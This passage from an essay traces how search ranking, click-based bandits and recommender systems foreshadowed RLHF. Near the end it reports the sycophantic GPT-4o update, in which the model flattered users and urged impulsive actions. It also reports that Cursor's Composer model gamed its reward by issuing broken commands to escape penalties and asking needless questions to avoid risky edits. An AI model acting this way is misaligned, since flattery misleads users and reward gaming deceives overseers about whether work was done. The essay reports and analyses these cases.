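The clearest personal link is to interactive shaping, since Bradley Knox, who developed TAMER with Stone, co-wrote *Power to the People*, which also cites Cobot. Amershi and colleagues complained that different fields used different names for much the same thing, such as "relevance feedback" in search and "socially guided machine learning" in robotics. They thought this hid progress and could lead people to duplicate work. If so, a researcher working on language models could not have counted on the methods spreading quickly between fields, and might have reinvented learning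 from human feedback without knowing about any of these systems.

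## Human raters and learned ranking at Google and Microsoft

Search companies paid thousands of people to judge results under written instructions and used the judgments to improve a product for all users, whereas tools such as Crayons and CueFlik learned from one user at a time. By 2005, Microsoft researchers had trained a neural network on such judgments, using the same formula that developers now use to train reward models.

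### Test collections

People judged search results by hand long before the web. In the 1960s the librarian Cyril Cleverdon, at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, wanted to compare ways of indexing scientific papers. He assembled a fixed set of documents and questions, and people judged which documents answered which questions. He could then try any indexing method on the same questions and count how many of the right documents it found.

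The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which a US government standards institute has run since 1992, extended this method to collections too large for anyone to judge in full. TREC's assessors typically judge only the documents that the competing systems rank near the top, and the scoring treats the rest as irrelevant. Researchers can then test new systems on the stored judgments without collecting more, but a system gets no credit for finding a relevant document that nobody judged.

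A researcher also has to turn the judgments into a score. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le) describes two scores that TREC used for question-answering systems. Before 2002, a system earned 1 if its first correct answer was at the top of its list, 1/2 if it was second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Later, only the top answer counted.

### Google's raters

By 2008 Google routinely used trained evaluators. Google (2008) described showing them a complete page of results, two pages side by side, or a single result to rate on several dimensions. The evaluators, whom Google now calls Search Quality Raters, work for outside companies. Google has said there are more than 10,000 of them, while TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), a post on a search marketing blog, gives a figure of about 16,000.

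Google's raters all work from the same written guidelines. These were once confidential, but they leaked so often that Google decided to publish them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). The full version came out in 2015, at about 160 pages. The September 2025 edition has 182 pages and was still current in April 2026. Google revises the text as the web changes. Google (2023) simplified its definitions of how well a result meets a user's need in November 2023 and added guidance on short videos and forum pages. In its 2025 revisions, Google defined generative AI and told raters to give the lowest rating to AI-written pages that add nothing of value.

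*Introducing the Google Page Quality Rating Scorecard* (Shepard, 2024) explains to website owners that a rater gives each page two scores. Page Quality, from Lowest to Highest, rates the page itself, including the expertise behind it and whether readers can trust it. A health site with articles by doctors at a medical institution would score well. Needs Met, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets, rates how well the page fits the search. An excellent article on diabetes has high quality but fails to meet the need of someone looking for a bus timetable. With a single score, raters would have had to decide for themselves how to weigh quality against fit.

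When an engineer proposes a change to the search engine, raters often see two sets of results for the same search, one with the change and one without. They choose the set they prefer and give their reasons. This is a pairwise comparison of the kind that developers of language models now collect. Google has published yearly counts of its tests, first reported by Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*, then in a Google blog post and on the company's page *Improving Search with rigorous testing*:

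| Year | Quality tests with raters | Side-by-side experiments | Changes launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 130,336 | 18,015 | 1,653 |
| 2019 | 383,605 | 62,937 | over 3,600 |
| 2023 | 719,326 | 124,942 | 4,781 |

The growth was not steady, since the search software vendor Nozzle quotes 595,429 quality tests for 2018. These figures count tests rather than individual ratings, so they do not directly give the number of judgments people made. Even so, Google was running thousands of side-by-side experiments each year before anyone applied RLHF to a language model.

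Besides using raters, Google tries changes on a small share of real users, usually 0.1% at first, and compares them with a control group on what they click, how long they take and how often they give up. Engineers and analysts then review all the results. The rating guidelines also influence what engineers try to build. In a 2016 talk that Nozzle quotes, a Google speaker said that when people wonder why the company is doing something, the reason is often to bring the results closer to what the guidelines describe. Google therefore had a loop in which engineers proposed changes, people compared the results, and the company kept the changes that people preferred, with the engineers doing the work that an RL algorithm does in RLHF.

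### Scoring a ranked list

Ratings of single pages do not say how good a whole list is. A common measure is the normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which gives most weight to the top of the list, where people look first. It has three steps:

1. Turn each grade into a gain of 2^grade − 1. Grades of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 become gains of 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15.
2. Divide each gain by the base-2 logarithm of (position + 1). The divisor is 1 for the first result, 1.58 for the second and 2 for the third. Add up the results.
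3. Divide the total by the total for the best possible order, so that a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose three results have grades of 2, 3 and 0, in that order. Their gains are 3, 7 and 0, so the total is 3/1 + 7/1.58 + 0/2 = 7.42. In the ideal order, the grades are 3, 2 and 0, and the total is 7/1 + 3/1.58 + 0/2 = 8.89. The nDCG is 7.42 / 8.89 = 0.83.

One of the formula's value judgments is that a page with a grade of 4 is worth as much as five pages with a grade of 2 in the same position, although no rater said so. Developers who train a reward model on comparisons avoid this particular choice because they don't have to assign values to grades.

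### RankNet

In 2004 Microsoft's researchers and its web search team began working together to improve the company's search results. The method they published the next year was RankNet. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, trained a neural network to score documents so that sorting by score reproduced people's judgments. It worked as follows:

1. For each search, a simpler program fetched up to 1,000 documents. Another program described each document by 569 numbers. Many of these were counts, which came from comparing the search terms with the document's title, address and text, and with the text of links to it.
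2. People graded some of the documents from 1 (a poor match) to 5 (an excellent match).
3. The program formed pairs of documents that came from the same search and had different grades.
4. The network gave each document in a pair its own score. If document A scores s_A and document B scores s_B, the predicted probability that A should rank above B is

   P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

5. If people gave A the higher grade, the penalty was −log P.
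6. The program adjusted the network to raise A's score and lower B's. The push was proportional to 1 − P, the probability that the network had given to the wrong order.

The push is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when A is ahead by 3 points, and 0.95 when A is behind by 3 points, so the pairs that the network gets most wrong have the most influence. After training, the network scores each document once and the search engine sorts the documents by score. Having the network compare documents two at a time would have been too slow for a search engine.

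The probability in step 4 is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the score of a document in place of the reward of a reply. The penalty in step 5 is the one for training a reward model. Putting the formula into −log P gives

RankNet: log(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Reward model: log(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

RankNet's formula and the reward model's formula differ only in the letter used for the score. Replacing the search query with a prompt and the documents with replies turns RankNet's training procedure into the one used for a reward model.

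Burges and colleagues cited Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper but considered its assumptions too restrictive. The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength, so with finite strengths no item can be certain to beat another. Burges's team wanted to allow training data in which A certainly ranks above B and B certainly ranks above C. In practice the difference matters little, because the network's predictions never reach certainty either. Training on such pairs keeps pushing the scores further apart.

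They also worked out that if A beats B with a probability of 0.6 and B beats C with a probability of 0.6, the formula requires A to beat C with a probability of 0.69. People's choices need not obey this rule, as Thurstone's students showed with homicide and rape. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, pointed out that RankNet can still train on contradictory preferences, such as those of a confused judge who puts A above B, B above C and C above A. RankNet needs only a list of pairs, which could also come from people comparing documents directly.

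Microsoft's team derived its pairs from grades instead. It had 17,004 searches by English-speaking users in the US market and trained on two thirds of them, which gave 384,314 documents and 3,464,289 pairs, or about nine pairs per document. Grading takes less work than comparing here, because each additional graded document can be paired with every differently graded document for the same search. But each judge's own idea of what a 3 means also affects every one of those pairs.

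Microsoft had originally collected the grades to evaluate the top results of its search engine, not to train a network, and some of the documents marked "poor" were quite relevant. To give the network examples of irrelevant documents, Burges's team added randomly chosen ungraded ones and treated them as low relevance.

They tested six systems on 2,834 searches that they had kept out of training, and measured nDCG over the first 15 results:

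| System | nDCG | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PRank, quadratic | 0.327 | 39 h 52 min |
| PRank, linear | 0.412 | 11 min |
| Large-margin PRank | 0.454 | 10 h 23 min |
| RankProp | 0.460 | 23 min |
| RankNet, one layer | 0.477 | 1 h 7 min |
| RankNet, two layers | 0.488 | 5 h 51 min |

The PRank systems learned to predict each document's grade, including the boundaries between grades. Burges and colleagues argued that this makes the problem harder than necessary, since a search engine only has to get the order right. RankProp was a neural network that trained on single documents. RankNet beat all of these systems, but the difference between its one-layer and two-layer versions was not statistically significant. The scores were low partly because people had graded only about 1% of the test documents. As in TREC's collections, a relevant document that nobody had graded counted as irrelevant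 and pushed graded ones down the list.

RankNet's input was 569 numerical features chosen by programmers, not the text of the documents. Some preference-based RL systems likewise required users to supply a list of features. A one-layer network, which adds up weighted features, did almost as well as the deeper one. A reward model for language has to assess qualities such as accuracy and tone, which are hard to express as features of this kind. The training procedure would carry over, however, and Burges and colleagues noted that it worked with any model whose output changes smoothly with its parameters.

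Microsoft used RankNet in its search engine. According to Burges's Microsoft retrospective, *RankNet*, the earlier system took several days on a cluster to produce a ranking model, while RankNet took a couple of hours on one machine and gave better results.

### Making the top of the list count

RankNet is trained to reduce the number of pairs in the wrong order, and a mistake at the bottom of the list counts as much as one at the top. Suppose a search has only two relevant pages, at positions 1 and 15. Thirteen irrelevant pages stand above the second relevant one, which makes 13 wrong pairs. Moving the first relevant page down to position 4 and the second up to position 10 leaves 3 + 8 = 11 wrong pairs. This is an improvement by RankNet's measure, but a user who looks only at the first few results would be worse off. If the relevant pages have a grade of 1 and the others 0, nDCG falls from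 0.77 to 0.44.

Ordinary methods can't train directly on nDCG because a small change in a score usually leaves the order of documents, and therefore nDCG, unchanged. nDCG jumps only when two documents swap places, so it provides no signal about which direction to move the scores. LambdaRank, developed by Burges and colleagues, avoids this problem because training needs only the size and direction of each score adjustment, not a formula for the overall penalty. It multiplies RankNet's adjustment for each pair of documents by the change in nDCG that would result from swapping them. Swapping a relevant page with an irrelevant one at positions 1 and 2 changes nDCG about 60 times as much as the same swap at positions 14 and 15, so training focuses mostly on the top of the list.

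They chose this rule by trying ten candidates on web search data and keeping the best. LambdaRank did better than RankNet on web searches, and its one-layer version roughly matched a two-layer RankNet over the longer lists. On a smaller set of 400 searches from a company's internal network, the improvement was not statistically significant. Reorganizing RankNet's calculation in the same way made it train five to eight times faster.

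LambdaMART, the third version, replaced the neural network with several hundred or more small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. In 2010, a Microsoft team used a combination of LambdaMART models to win a Yahoo competition for which 1,055 teams had registered. Burges wrote in his retrospective that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was using such tree models at the time. He thought fast training had mattered more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team run more experiments on more data.

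Microsoft's three systems put a learned model of human judgment into a commercial product more than a decade before InstructGPT. None of them used RL, which was unnecessary because the pages already exist, so a search engine can score every candidate and put the best first. TAMER could likewise score every possible move in Tetris.

### Preferences from clicks

Paid judges are slow, and they have to guess what another person wanted from a search. Users know what they wanted, but their clicks are hard to interpret because people tend to click on the top results. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University proposed treating clicks as comparisons between results instead of as absolute judgments of relevance. If someone skips the first result and clicks on the second, they have probably seen both and preferred the second.

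Lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, *Learning to Rank* (2014), give an example in which a user clicks on the second and fourth of five results. A program can infer from this that the second result is better than the first, and that the fourth is better than the first and third. It infers nothing about the fifth, which the user may never have looked at. The slides cite a user study in which such preferences were less biased than raw click counts and agreed moderately well with explicit relevance judgments.

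Every preference of this kind favors a lower result over a higher one, so a program could satisfy all of them by reversing the list. A designer has to prevent that, for example by limiting how far the new ranking can move from the old one. The drift penalty in RLHF is a similar remedy for a different problem.

Joachims trained a method now known as RankSVM on these preferences, with the same one-point margin that Akrour's team later used for robot trajectories. The *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* sets RankSVM's penalty beside RankNet's. If t is the preferred document's lead, the two are

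RankSVM: max(0, 1 − t)

RankNet: log(1 + e^−t)

When the preferred document leads by 2 points, RankSVM's penalty is 0 and RankNet's is 0.13. When it trails by 1 point, the penalties are 2 and 1.31. Both formulas push scores in the same direction, and the choice between them matters less than the decision to train on pairs.

Joachims also used clicks to compare whole search engines. In interleaving, a user sees one unlabeled list that mixes the results of two rankers. In a common version, the rankers take turns adding results, like captains picking teams, and a coin toss decides which goes first in each round. Suppose that ranker A's list is p, q, r and ranker B's list is q, s, p. A wins the first toss and adds p, and B adds its best remaining result, q. B wins the next toss and adds s, and A adds r. If the user clicks on q and s, B wins this search by two clicks to none. An ordinary experiment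 would show A's results to some users and B's to others, so differences between the users would blur the comparison. With interleaving, each user unknowingly compares both rankers, and no paid raters are needed.

In 2009 Yisong Yue and Joachims turned this into a learning method, which they called the dueling bandits problem. Where a contextual bandit tries one option, a dueling bandit tries two and learns only which one won. For a search engine whose ranking depends on a list of weights, Yue and Joachims's method repeats these steps:

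1. Make a rival ranker by moving the current weights a short distance in a random direction.
2. Interleave the two rankers' results for the next search.
3. If the rival wins, move the current weights a smaller distance in the same direction. Otherwise leave them alone.

Users bear the cost of a poor rival, so Yue and Joachims measured how much worse the displayed rankers were than the best possible one. For each search, this regret is

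regret = P(best beats A) + P(best beats B) − 1

If the best ranker would beat A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.7, the regret is 0.3. If A and B are both as good as the best ranker, each probability is 0.5 and the regret is 0. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the rankers, the average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of searches grows.

This method improves a policy from human preferences without a reward model, so it is weak evidence for the claim that somebody would inevitably have combined a reward model with RL. Search researchers could easily collect fresh comparisons, and their ranker had few enough weights for random changes to find improvements. A random change to the millions of weights in a language model would almost never improve its writing, so the method would not have worked on text without changes. Researchers with a search background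 might still have looked for a way to train on the comparisons directly, as DPO later did.

### Whether ratings affect Google's rankings

Microsoft wrote openly about training on human grades. Google's long-standing advice to website owners seems to rule out such training for its own search engine. It tells users that it uses raters' responses to evaluate changes, but that they "don't directly impact how our search results are ranked." It made the same point in 2023 and has explained that no group of people could rate hundreds of billions of constantly changing pages.

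In August 2024, a federal judge in Washington ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and found that user data improved search quality at every stage of the process. The judge's later decision on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), described two ranking models, RankEmbed and its successor RankEmbedBERT. Google trained both models mainly on a portion of 70 days of search logs and the scores that raters gave to web pages. Google also used these scores to measure the quality of its results, so, like Microsoft, it had turned its evaluation data into training data.

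The finding rests on 2023 trial testimony by Google staff, including Pandu Nayak, a vice president for search. He called RankEmbedBERT "one of those very strong impact things" and said it helped most with rare searches, where understanding language matters more. RankEmbed needed a hundredth of the data used to train earlier ranking models and gave better results.

Google's statement is correct in the narrow sense that a rater who gives a page a low score does not move that page down the list. But the scores help train a model that then ranks pages no rater has seen. Most readers would take "don't directly impact" to mean that ratings are used only to check the results, which is wrong for at least these two models. Raters for a language model have the same kind of influence, since their judgment of one reply changes how the model answers other people.

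The court record does not separate the effect of raters' scores from that of the logs, and other parts of Google's system depend on clicks alone. One of them, Navboost, trains on 13 months of clicks and searches, an amount that would take Microsoft's Bing more than 17 years to collect. The court also did not say when Google began training on raters' scores. RankEmbedBERT is named after BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, so Microsoft's papers are better evidence for work before 2017.

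The data that the court ordered Google to share with competitors included the clicks and searches behind RankEmbed but not the raters' scores, which the government had conceded that Google could keep. The court treated the clicks differently because they were a product of Google's unlawful contracts. A competitor with enough money can also hire its own raters, but it has no such way to get clicks from Google's users.

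The case also shows that little of this data was used directly to train language models. Google considered using clicks and searches in the first stage of training its Gemini language models, but decided that the benefit was too small to justify it. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI testified that their companies did not use such data at that stage either. Google's search team did use some "Search data" to adapt a Gemini model to write the AI summaries that appear above search results, but the government never established what the data was or how much it mattered. Google has the world's largest record of search behavior, but apparently found it of limited use for teaching a model to write. Clicks show which page someone chose, but training a model to write answers requires information about whether the answers are good.

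### The people who rate

Raters could supply that kind of judgment, and the contractors who employed them moved into AI work. Appen, an Australian company, supplied Google with raters for search and for its chatbot. In early 2023, after a campaign with the Alphabet Workers Union, raters in the United States won a raise from as little as $10 an hour to about $14. Google ended its contract with Appen in early 2024.

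In September 2025 *The Guardian* reported on raters at another contractor, GlobalLogic, who judge the answers of Gemini and of Google's AI summaries. Pay started at about $16 an hour. Raters described tight time limits and tasks on subjects they knew little about, including medicine. *Wired* reported the same month that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, amid a dispute over pay and conditions. Because GlobalLogic employs the raters, Google can change how much rating it buys without dismissing anyone itself.

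These conditions affect the data as well as the workers. A rater with a few minutes to check a long medical answer will tend to reward an answer that looks right. Even with unlimited time, people in the experiment that Casper and colleagues cite missed many errors. Search raters face a milder version of this problem, because they can often see quickly whether a page answers a simple query.

Rating chatbots instead of search results needed no new kind of worker, since the contractors already knew how to recruit people in many countries, train them on a long document and check their consistency. But Google's raters began judging chatbots after ChatGPT had already made RLHF the industry's standard method, so their later work is not independent evidence that search companies would have invented it. Before 2017, the search companies had a supply of human judgments and, at Microsoft, a published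 way to turn them into a reward model, both developed to sell a better search engine.

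## Yahoo's front page and the optimization of clicks

A rater can judge whether a page answers a search, but cannot easily say which news story a stranger would like to read, so news sites learned from clicks. In 2009 Yahoo's front page was among the most visited pages on the internet. Its most prominent panel, the Today Module, showed four articles and featured one of them with a large picture and a summary. Editors refreshed a pool of candidate articles every hour, and software had to pick the best one to feature for each visitor.

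In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), Li, Chu and colleagues treated choosing news articles for each user as a contextual bandit problem, with the aim of getting more clicks. Three of the four worked at Yahoo, and the fourth, Robert Schapire of Princeton, was visiting.

### One choice and one reward

The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to find the best one without wasting too much money on the others. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also gets some information before each pull. On Yahoo's front page, this information described the visitor and the articles in the pool, and the reward was 1 if the visitor clicked the featured article and 0 otherwise.

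Regret, the measure that Yue and Joachims used for rankers, is here the number of clicks that the best choices would draw on average, minus the number that the program's choices draw. If showing each of 1,000 visitors the best article for that visitor would have drawn 60 clicks, and the program's choices drew 45, the regret is 15.

In full RL, an action also changes what happens next. For example, if a thermostat leaves the heater off, the room will be colder at its next decision. In a bandit problem, what one visitor sees doesn't affect which visitor comes next, so the program only has to predict the immediate reward of each option.

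Developers usually train language models in the same one-step form, with the prompt as the context and the whole response as the action. The main difference is that Yahoo's program chose from only a small pool of options.

A program that always features the article with the most clicks so far may never discover a better one. The simplest remedy, ε-greedy, features a random article in a small fraction ε of visits and the article with the highest estimated click rate in the rest. But the random choices ignore past results, so they include articles that have already drawn few clicks as often as articles that nobody has seen.

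### LinUCB

The algorithm that Li and colleagues proposed, LinUCB, gives each article an estimated click rate plus a bonus for uncertainty, and features the article with the highest total. An article estimated at 0.04 with a bonus of 0.01 has a total of 0.05, so it loses to an article estimated at 0.03 with a bonus of 0.03. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Describe the visitor by six numbers. Five of them say how closely the visitor resembles each of five groups of readers with similar tastes, and the sixth is always 1. Li and colleagues had formed the groups from over 1,000 facts about users, including age, sex, location and earlier activity on Yahoo.
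2. For each article, multiply the six numbers by that article's own six weights and add up the results. This is the estimated probability of a click.
3. Add the bonus, which is

   α × √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

   where x is the list of six numbers, A is a matrix that summarizes the visitors who have already seen the article, and α sets how much exploration to do.
4. Feature the article with the highest total.
5. Record whether the visitor clicked, and update that article's weights and its matrix A.

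The formula is easiest to follow if the only number describing a visitor is the one that is always 1, so that every visitor looks the same. A then equals 1 plus the number of times the article has appeared. In this example, α is 0.3. An older article has appeared 899 times and drawn 36 clicks, so its estimate is 36/900 = 0.04 and its bonus is 0.3/√900 = 0.01. A newer article has appeared 99 times and drawn 3 clicks, so its estimate is 3/100 = 0.03 and its bonus is 0.3/√100 = 0.03. LinUCB features the newer article because its total is 0.06 and the older one's is 0.05. If the next 28 visitors all ignore the newer article, its total falls below 0.05 and LinUCB returns to the older one.

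With all six numbers, the bonus also depends on who is visiting. An article shown mostly to one group of readers gets a small bonus for that group and a larger one for everyone else. Two years later, Akrour's team used similar reasoning to choose which robot behavior to show an expert.

Li and colleagues also tested a hybrid version in which all articles share some weights. A click on one article therefore helps the program estimate the click rates of others, which matters most when each article has had few readers.

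### Testing on recorded traffic

Testing a new algorithm normally means running it on live visitors, which is slow and risks showing them poor choices. Old records are hard to use instead because they contain each visitor's response only to the article that Yahoo showed. Li and colleagues used records from a share of visits in which Yahoo had picked the featured article at random. Their test goes through the records one at a time. If the new algorithm would have picked the article that the visitor saw, the test counts the visitor's response and lets the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise, it discards the record.

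With 20 articles in the pool, the test would keep about one record in 20, or about 1.8 million of 36 million. Because the original choice of article was random, the remaining records are a fair sample, and Li and colleagues proved that the result matches on average what the algorithm would have achieved live. The proof assumes that visits are independent of one another.

They tuned each algorithm on 4.7 million records from 1 May 2009 and then ran it on about 36 million from 3 to 9 May. (The abstract gives the figure as over 33 million.) Yahoo kept its click rates secret, so the results are multiples of the click rate for random choice. The last column gives the results when the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data.

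| Algorithm | Clicks, all data | Clicks, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, ignoring who the visitor is | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| Uncertainty bonus, ignoring who the visitor is | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| ε-greedy, using visitor information | 1.769 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB, separate weights for each article | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, hybrid | 1.730 | 1.482 |

The abstract reports the best result with all the data, a 12.5% gain over the simplest algorithm. Most of that gain came from using information about the visitor, since ε-greedy gained 10.8% from the same information. The uncertainty bonus helped more when data were scarce, and the hybrid LinUCB then led by 20%. Each algorithm ran only once on one week of traffic.

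The assumption of independent visits also limits what the test can detect. If an algorithm drew more clicks with misleading headlines, and readers visited Yahoo less often as a result, the recorded visits would show only the extra clicks.

### Microsoft's Decision Service

John Langford, one of Li's co-authors, later joined Microsoft and worked on the Decision Service, a general system for contextual bandits that Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) described in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*. Its best-known use was on the home page of Microsoft's news site MSN, where it chose among tens of articles that editors had selected.

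The service did not need to choose articles uniformly at random, because it recorded the probability of showing each one and corrected for it afterwards. It picked an article at random in a third of visits and otherwise showed the one predicted to do best. With 30 articles, each had a probability of 0.33/30 = 0.011 of appearing through a random pick, and the favorite's total probability was 0.681. When the service evaluated another way of choosing, it counted a click on a rarely shown article as 1/0.011, or about 91 clicks, and a click on the favorite as about 1.5. Agarwal and colleagues say that a company can compare a billion policies this way using the data it would need for 21 A/B tests, in which different users see rival versions.

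Before the service, MSN's editors had ordered the articles themselves, and their ordering had beaten earlier attempts at machine learning. In a two-week test, the service raised the click rate by over 25% in one part of the page and by 5.3% in another part with ten times the traffic. MSN made the service the default for logged-in users in early 2016. The service needed constant retraining, because a policy trained on one day earned only 73% as many clicks the next day as a freshly trained one, and 46% the day after that.

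Online advertising uses similar predictions, since advertisers often pay only when someone clicks. An ad that pays $2 a click and has a 1% chance of being clicked is worth 2 cents per display, while an ad that pays 50 cents and has a 5% chance is worth 2.5 cents. The seller therefore needs accurate probabilities, whereas RankNet only had to put pages in the right order. TrackRevenue, a customer of the Decision Service, used it to choose landing pages for ads inside apps. Revenue was 18% higher than with a bandit algorithm that ignored context.

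The service's most interesting use for the history of language models was a technical support project. The context was a customer's question and the earlier dialogue, the actions were pointers to possible solutions, and the program lost reward when the customer asked for a human. The program thus learned from people's dissatisfaction with its responses to written questions, but it chose among existing solutions instead of writing its own. Agarwal and colleagues considered its results too preliminary to report. Their revised paper contains data from April 2017, so the project may not predate Christiano's experiment.

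### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

A site's goal is to have satisfied readers who come back, and clicks are only a proxy for that. Agarwal and colleagues checked that people did not visit MSN less often or stay for less time as clicks rose, and took this as a sign that clicks were a good measure there. MSN also had editors who chose the articles, whereas YouTube had to choose from whatever its users uploaded.

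In early 2011 YouTube's engineers began using machine learning to choose recommendations that would maximize clicks. According to Business Insider, views surged, but users hopped quickly from one video to the next instead of watching long ones to the end. The system counted a click as a success even when the video was not what the viewer expected, as in YouTube's later example of a tennis fan who clicks on what looks like footage of a Wimbledon match and finds a person in a bedroom talking about it.

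In 2012 YouTube began to favor videos that increased the time people spent watching. Views immediately fell by 20%, while watch time rose. In a post to video makers that year, YouTube conceded that the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for keeping people watching, and mentioned "cleavage thumbnails". YouTube also warned against new tricks, since some people had started making shorter videos so that viewers would finish them, and others longer ones to collect more minutes. A bandit model treats the set of options as given, so it doesn't account for video makers studying the reward and adapting to it.

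By 2016 YouTube was using deep neural networks to predict watch time. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the system as one of the largest of its kind. One network picked a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, and a second ranked them. The networks had about a billion parameters and learned from hundreds of billions of examples (The Morning Paper, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, 2016).

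The ranking network learned from displays that users had clicked on and displays they had ignored, but each click counted in proportion to the time the user then spent watching. Suppose YouTube displays two videos 1,000 times each:

| | Clicks | Average minutes watched | Total minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading title | 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 25/950 = 0.026 |
| Accurate title | 20 | 5 | 100 | 100/980 = 0.102 |

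The score is the total minutes divided by the number of displays that users ignored. Because clicks are rare, it is close to the average number of minutes per display, which is 0.025 for the first video and 0.1 for the second. The first video therefore scores about a quarter as high as the second, although it gets two and a half times as many clicks.

### Surveys and panels

Watch time is also a proxy. YouTube's later account was written by someone who had worked on recommendations for over ten years and who admitted to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. A system that maximizes watch time would count those evenings as successes. YouTube therefore asked users to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted watch time as valuable only if the user gave the video four or five.

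Most people do not fill in surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict the rating each user would have given, and held back some survey answers to check its predictions. This is a reward model for videos. YouTube does not say when it introduced the model. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured partly by surveys and the like and dislike buttons.

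Between 2014 and 2016 Facebook also paid panels of people to rate the posts in its news feed. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer surveys, and a paid panel avoids this bias. But paid raters may read a feed differently from people who open it in a spare moment.

Viewers can sincerely give five stars to a video claiming that the Earth is flat, because the rating measures only their satisfaction. In 2019, YouTube began demoting videos that came close to breaking its rules. Paid evaluators judged videos using written guidelines, much as Google's search raters do, and YouTube trained a model to extend their judgments to all videos. YouTube reported that Americans then spent 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to.

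YouTube also reports that when it demoted tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. The effect is small, and only the company can check it. If the figure is right, the system had been recommending videos that reduced watch time, which it was supposed to increase, presumably because the harm appeared only over weeks.

### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

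OpenAI trains on a weighted sum of several reward signals. The update had added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's responses. With invented numbers, suppose that the main signal gives a candid response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.3 and 0.7. If user ratings have a fifth of the weight, the candid response scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.62. If they have half, the candid response scores 0.55 and the flattering one 0.65. The flattering response scores higher once user ratings have more than a third of the weight, even though nobody has decided that flattery is good.

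OpenAI's explanation was similar. It believed that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. It did not isolate the cause, since the same update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

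The checks before release failed in a way that a YouTube engineer from 2011 might have recognized. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and got good results on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. But these measures reflected the same kind of short-term approval that the model had been trained to win, so they were unlikely to reveal the downsides of that training. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision.

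### Training on what users accept

The maker of Cursor, a program for writing code, uses its customers' behavior more directly. Its Tab feature predicts and suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and that the company trains the model with RL on records of which suggestions people accept and reject.

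The post's main result is a model that makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers made the same number of requests, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw far fewer that they did not want. The model seems to have learned mainly when to stay silent, which Cobot's designers had also hoped to teach.

The company extended the method to Composer, which carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing a version of the model, observing how users respond and converting the responses into rewards. A summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, says that the company released a new version every five hours, and that the share of Composer's edits that users kept rose by about 2%. It also reports two ways the model earned reward without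 doing the work. The model learned to issue broken commands, which let it escape a negative reward, and it put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions.

### A route through engagement data

Companies that learned from clicks had much of what RLHF needs. They had a policy that learned by one-step RL, a constant supply of human reactions and, at YouTube, a model that predicted people's ratings. They also had strong commercial reasons to keep improving them. By 2016 researchers were applying bandit learning to machine translation. A company with a popular language model would very likely have trained it on users' reactions, which supports the first of the four claims, that someone would have used human ratings in some form.

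The support for combining a reward model with RL is weaker, because the technical methods carry over badly to text. LinUCB, like TAMER, has to score every option before it chooses, and there are too many possible responses to do that. The tests at Yahoo and Microsoft count only the cases where the new system makes the same choice as the old one, but two language models almost never write the same long response. If a model gives each word in a 100-word response a probability of one half, the probability of the whole response is about 1 in 10³⁰, and Microsoft's correction would multiply a single thumbs-up by about 10³⁰. An engineer would need to predict how people would judge a response that nobody had seen. YouTube's survey model did this for videos, so a reward model would have been a natural next step, but clicks alone would not have produced one.

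The larger difficulty is timing, because clicks and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings come from people who already use a product, while paid raters can judge a model before it has users. Code completion would probably have been the easiest place to start, since a language model is useful there without any training on human judgments and users judge each suggestion by accepting or rejecting it. A general chatbot would have had to attract users first.

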